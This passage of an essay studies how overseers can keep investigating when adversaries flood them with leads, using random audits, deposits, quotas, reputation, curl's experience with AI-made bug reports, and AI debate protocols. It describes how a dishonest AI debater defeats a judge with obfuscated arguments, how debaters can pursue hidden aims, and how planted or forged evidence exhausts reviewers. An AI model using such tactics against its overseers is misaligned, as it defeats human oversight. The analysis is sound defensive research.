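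The reserve works better against somebody who keeps going. If a violator acts once in each of 50 separate periods and the overseer makes a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

With 100 planted leads in every period, it is still 0.60. This matters most when the violator's acts never pass triage, because the lottery is the only way to find them. If violations do produce leads, an overseer who relied on leads alone would have a 95% chance of catching a repeat violator within five periods, even with a detection probability of only 0.45 per period.

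### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) made a similar distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* between two ways the US Congress can oversee federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by examining a sample of what the agencies do. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups check the agencies and raise complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that this is a sensible use of its time, not neglect of its duty.

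Leads work like fire alarms, and a random reserve is a kind of police patrol. In the 1,000-event example, alarms find more violations. An overseer who spent all 100 investigations on random checks would find one violation per period on average. One who followed leads would find 9, or 4.5 after the adversary had planted 100 leads.

Fire alarms, however, depend on who pulls them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe congressional committees responding to alarms from groups dissatisfied with an agency's decisions. These complaints can be accurate, but they leave out violations that nobody outside has noticed or that harm nobody with the means to complain. They also let people with an interest in the outcome decide where Congress looks. Patrols cover those gaps. MacDonald and McGrath note that committees also spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, so Congress uses both methods.

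### The cost of checking at random

A random reserve may seem wasteful because, without planted leads, random checks find fewer violations than investigations of leads. About one lead in 11 is a real violation, compared with one event in 100, so 20 investigations of leads find 1.8 violations on average, and 20 random checks find 0.2.

| Investigations in reserve | Violations found per period, none planted | Violations found per period, 100 planted leads | Chance of catching a violator who never produces a lead, over 50 periods |
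|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 22% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 64% |

(The last column assumes that no leads are planted.) With a reserve of 20, inspectors find about 1.5 fewer violations per period in normal times and about 0.7 fewer during the flood. The loss shrinks as leads become less likely to be violations, but the reserve doesn't increase the total number found until the flood is enormous. In this example, the adversary would have to plant about 8,000 leads before a lead was no more likely than a randomly chosen event to be a violation.

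Counting violations treats them all as equally important, though. If the overseer is mainly worried about minor, common offences, the objection is sound and the reserve should be tiny. The objection is much weaker if a few violations could do great harm and the people responsible know how to avoid triage. Investigations that follow leads don't threaten these people, so their chance of being discovered is 64% with the reserve and zero without it.

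Random checks also give the overseer evidence of how many violations triage drops, which investigating leads alone can't provide. With 20 random checks in each of 50 periods, the overseer would find about ten violations, including about one that triage had dropped. Ten is too few to measure how well triage works, but if triage had dropped several of them, that would be a strong sign that it was failing.

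With AI investigators, an overseer should randomly select which investigations humans review, instead of which events to investigate. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, an overseer could investigate all 1,000 events for $110, but human review would still be scarce. If SherAgent's staff chose at random the ten investigations they checked each day, out of about 550, each would have a 1.8% chance of human review, and an adversary could not lower that chance much without planting hundreds of extra alerts a day. The selection would have to include alerts that the agent had dismissed, because otherwise no person would see the ones it dismissed by mistake.

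## Making whoever raises a lead bear the cost of checking it

A random reserve protects part of the budget, but someone can still use up the rest if their leads take less effort to raise than to check. An overseer could narrow that gap by making whoever raises a lead do more of the work or pay for it. Software maintainers and conference organisers have tried versions of this since AI made plausible reports and papers easy to produce.

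### The reports sent to curl

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In January 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying people who reported security vulnerabilities. Since April 2019 these bounties had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports had been right in earlier years, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, partly because people were sending in reports that language models had made up. One example in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a faulty function, a crash and a debugging session, none of which existed.

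A team of seven assessed three or four reports a week at that time. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), each assessment usually involved several people and took from hours to several days. A sender who was right 5% of the time could expect about $58 per report, so anyone who could produce reports for less than that would profit, even though 19 out of 20 wasted the team's time.

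Stenberg first tried simpler remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked only partly. The bounty ended on January 31, and Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl security moves again* that the number of reports had fallen substantially by late February.

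Reports soon increased again, but these were mostly accurate. In April they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Stenberg (2026, *ignore the slop*) says invented reports have been practically absent since the spring. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were improving at the same time. Other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports in 2025, so bounties alone do not explain curl's trouble.

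Accurate reports were harder to cope with. The team can close an invented report once somebody finds that the function it describes does not exist. For a real vulnerability, the team has to assess its severity, write a fix, find when the fault first appeared and publish a warning. In October, about ten reports a day arrived for a week or so. At four hours each, that is about 40 hours of work a day. The team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities either, because if it refuses to register a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

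In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Nothing urgent came up, though Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. Since October 26 the team has asked people to post all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions would qualify for public posting. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each vulnerability.

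curl had asked to join OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches free software for security flaws. On November 5 the service sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email. The team agreed that five of the claims were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. A second batch of 25 arrived in the first week of December, and the team put it aside until after its next release (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*).

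The bounty hunters wanted money and Anthropic wanted to help, so the reports were noise rather than adversarial agenda setting. They still support the premise that a plausible lead takes less effort to make than to check, at least for software. They also suggest that an adversary would do better with true but trivial leads than with invented ones, because the team can't dismiss a true report on sight.

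### Deposits

People keep suggesting to Stenberg that curl charge a small fee for each report. He has resisted because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people with real findings. A milder version is a deposit that the overseer returns if the lead proves real and keeps otherwise.

If a sender's leads are real a share v of the time, the reward is R, the deposit is D and each lead takes w of effort to produce, then sending one is profitable when

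v × R > (1 − v) × D + w

If a report takes negligible effort and earns curl's average reward of $1,150 when it is right, a sender who is right 5% of the time breaks even at a deposit of about $61, and one who is right 15% of the time breaks even at about $203. A $100 deposit would therefore discourage only the first sender.

An adversary who plants leads isn't interested in the reward. If hiding a violation is worth a million dollars, losing 100 deposits of $100 is a minor expense. But the deposit can still help if it covers the cost of an investigation. In the 1,000-event example, the deposits on 100 planted leads would pay for 100 more investigations, and the overseer could check all 198 leads. This works only if the overseer can hire investigators at short notice. In May, Stenberg wanted companies to fund more developers but said it was a little late for that to help in the short term.

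Honest informants would also lose their deposits most of the time, since only 9 of the 98 honest leads in the example are real. Suppose the deposit keeps away all the planted leads and a share h of the honest ones. The overseer then finds 9 × (1 − h) violations on average, compared with 4.5 during the flood without a deposit, so the deposit is worthwhile if it deters fewer than half of the honest informants. When there is no flood, the deposit only reduces the number of violations found. An overseer could avoid this by asking for deposits only when leads exceed the budget. The calculation assumes that the informants who stay away know no more than the others, but an employee with good evidence and little money might be among the first to stay away.

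The overseer must also decide what counts as a real lead. If the OSS-Scanner findings had come with deposits, refunding only confirmed vulnerabilities would have returned 5 of the 45 deposits, while refunding any real bug would have returned 41. The strict rule would penalize people for reporting real faults, but the lenient one would let an adversary plant true but trivial leads at almost no cost.

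### Quotas and compulsory explanations

A quota limits how many leads one person can raise. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals for changes to its code, whether or not AI wrote them (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five papers for 2027.

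STOC's programme committee was worried about AI-generated papers that their own authors did not understand. STOC's last two conferences had each drawn about 800 submissions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665 submissions, slightly above that range even with the limit.

ICLR, a large AI conference, lets each author submit up to 20 papers for 2027, but only one that has no author with the publication record to qualify as a reviewer. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no such author. Organisers rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the others at about half the usual rate, but ICLR says many were excellent. The limit therefore restricts some good newcomers, as well as established researchers from other fields. The STOC committee puts ICLR's 2027 submissions at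 60,000, three times the previous year's figure, so the quotas have not stopped the growth there either.

Quotas limit how many leads each person can submit, which helps against a few prolific senders, but they don't limit the number of people. With a limit of five leads per person, an adversary with 20 identities could plant 100. Quotas therefore work better when identities are hard to acquire. On curl's old reporting system, a person could get another identity by opening a new account. STOC requires every author to be a named human, which makes false identities harder to use, though an adversary could still recruit real people. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that their rule gives qualified researchers a reason to sell their names to papers they did not work on.

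STOC also requires authors to submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each paper. An author must give the talk on camera, and the committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Authors do nearly all of the work, because reviewers don't have to watch. At 25 minutes each, videos for all 1,665 papers would run for almost 700 hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This could penalise good researchers who speak badly, though authors can ask the committee chair for an exception to any of the rules (STOC).

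The video tests whether an author understands the paper. That makes sense for STOC, which wants speakers who can answer questions, but a competent liar would pass. The test would work better against someone who uses AI to produce planted leads in bulk without reading them. The committee calls its rules experiments and will not announce its decisions on papers until February 2027.

Requirements of this kind can become easier to meet as AI improves. Vulnerability reporters once had to work hard to write a demonstration that triggered the fault, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. A demonstration still saves the curl team time because they can run it. Written explanations have become less useful to the team because AI models pad them to hundreds of lines. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words. An overseer should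 choose requirements more for how much checking they save than for how much trouble they cause the sender.

### Reputation

An overseer can also give priority to people whose earlier leads proved right. This doesn't burden honest informants once they have a record, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Stenberg expects curl to need more information about how reporters have behaved elsewhere, although the reputation system on curl's reporting platform was not enough to stop the flood of reports in 2025.

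A source can earn a reputation with true information and later use it to plant a lie, as the KGB did when Zhomov gave the CIA an accurate list of its lost agents. A very good record can even be a bad sign. Suppose 90% of sources are honest and right 80% of the time, while the other 10% are adversaries who supply only true leads until the overseer trusts them. A source whose first ten leads are all right has odds of being honest of

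9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 to 1

or slightly less than an even chance. The honest sources make mistakes, so few of them have a perfect record. The effect is smaller if adversaries are rarer or honest sources more accurate.

A source may also earn trust by reporting trivial truths. Someone with a good AI tool could build an excellent record on minor bugs, so the overseer should give more credit for findings that mattered and that hurt whoever might be behind the source. Limiting the effort spent on any single lead, whatever its source's record, also helps, because an adversary who spends months earning trust can then waste only a fixed amount of time with each lie.

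### Arguments too large to check

Researchers have studied a similar problem in AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. The judge can examine only a tiny part of the argument, and the debaters determine which part.

In the basic version, one debater breaks its answer down into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this with the challenged claim until they reach one the judge can check directly. If an argument splits into ten claims at each of three levels, the judge checks one claim at the bottom instead of 1,000. This works if an honest debater can always steer the judge towards the flaw in a dishonest argument.

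In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that people taking part in trial debates often could not do this. The dishonest side can use an obfuscated argument, which defeats the honest side as follows:

1. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with many plausible claims, at least one of which is false.
2. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong and therefore that there is a flaw, but not where.
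3. The honest debater has to guess which claim to challenge, and usually picks a true one.
4. The judge checks a small piece of that claim and finds nothing wrong.

The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either. The judge hears one debater say the argument is sound and the other say it has a mistake somewhere. The judge would hear much the same if the argument were sound and its critic were lying.

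Suppose, for example, that two debaters disagree about whether 8,633 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is different, so the honest debater knows that 8,633 is not prime, but not what its factors are. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, and claims that it has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61 and none from 62 to 92. (If it is not prime, it must have a factor in one of these ranges, because its square root is just under 93.) Only the third claim is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97, but the honest debater can't tell from the remainder which claim to challenge first. Anyone can try every possible divisor of a number this small, but that would be hopeless for a number with 617 digits, such as the RSA-2048 challenge number that Barnes and Christiano discuss.

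They doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they were studying.

A judge learns little from checking a few steps of a long argument if one false step can ruin it. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check ten. If one step is false, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. A judge who starts with 50% confidence in the argument and finds no flaw in ten steps should end up only 50.3% confident. But if it took 200 false steps to ruin the argument, ten checks would expose a bad version about 89% of the time.

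Barnes and Christiano deducted a few points from whichever debater directed the judge's attention by choosing the next claim to examine. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could ask the same question repeatedly until the debate ran out of time. The penalty works like a deposit and discourages stalling, but it can't defeat an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know which claim is worth losing points to examine.

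### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into claims. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

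The prover gains or loses points in proportion to the size of the error, depending on whether it is right about the error's direction. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimate and the human judgement. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between the estimate for a claim and what the estimates for its parts imply.

Suppose exactly one of four claims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 points and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, so on average it gains nothing. If all four claims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimate is still 75%, the same choice gains 0.25 points every time. A prover therefore gains points on average by raising claims it can support, but not by raising claims it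 is as unsure about as the estimator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. If an honest prover knows the answers to all its claims and its argument is stable, it can expect at least 1 / ρᵈ⁺¹ points against any estimator, however powerful. Here d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computing, that limits the prover's average score to

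a / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that more computing can reduce. Apart from this margin, a prover that is right 60% of the time can be held to 60% of the score guaranteed to an honest one.

These results hold on average, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs the estimator using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one some other way. The bound on the estimator's compute includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

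### The stability assumption

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 1,000.

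Without stability, a dishonest estimator could spread one large error across many claims. Each estimate would then be so close to correct that the prover would gain almost nothing by exposing its error.

When stability fails, the estimator can still defeat a false argument, but a prover with a true but fragile argument may lose. Deposits put honest informants at a similar disadvantage. Mathematical proofs are fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs of mathematical claims for a computer to check, and debate only claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

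The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it by changing the definition of stability, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves open how to train language models this way. Earlier experiments in which language models debated in front of other models had some encouraging results. AIDA, the alert investigator with a critic and a judge, is a similar practical system, but its critic has to find the flaws itself, as in ordinary debate.

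*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate, more general concern that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth while pursuing a hidden aim, such as disclosing information in the transcript that they should have withheld. Making honesty the winning strategy therefore does not stop debaters from using the debate for other purposes, and a true but distracting lead poses the same problem.

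### When the audited party supplies the evidence

All these remedies work differently when the material comes from the party under investigation. Quotas become easier to enforce, because the overseer knows who the sender is and the party can't get around a quota by opening a new account. But the party could use the quota as an excuse to leave out an incriminating record, so the quota should apply only to what it volunteers, not to what the overseer requests.

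Deposits could be a fee for the time spent checking volunteered material. The overseer could use the money to hire more staff, but an overseer who comes to depend on it has a reason to keep the audited party happy.

The idea behind prover-estimator debate applies well when the audited party needs the overseer's approval, as when a developer needs it to release an AI model. The overseer can treat a safety case that nobody can check as weak, without having to find its flaw. The developer then has a reason to supply an argument that is easy to test and still holds if it contains a few mistakes. This does not work in an inquiry meant only to gather information. The commission that investigated the financial crisis had no approval to withhold from Goldman Sachs and had to use a subpoena.

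Reputation is the weakest protection, because the audited party can choose which truths to disclose. Requiring an explanation is not much better if the person giving it lies well. A demonstration that the overseer can run independently is far more useful. If a developer says a model refuses a certain kind of request, the overseer can test this by making the request, but the model's own account of its reasons for refusing is much harder to test.

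Debate has the same weak point at its last step, where a judge has to decide a small claim correctly. A judge who checks that claim against a log the audited party could have edited may confirm a forgery, even if the earlier rounds went well. The last check therefore has to use a test the overseer runs or a record the audited party can't alter.
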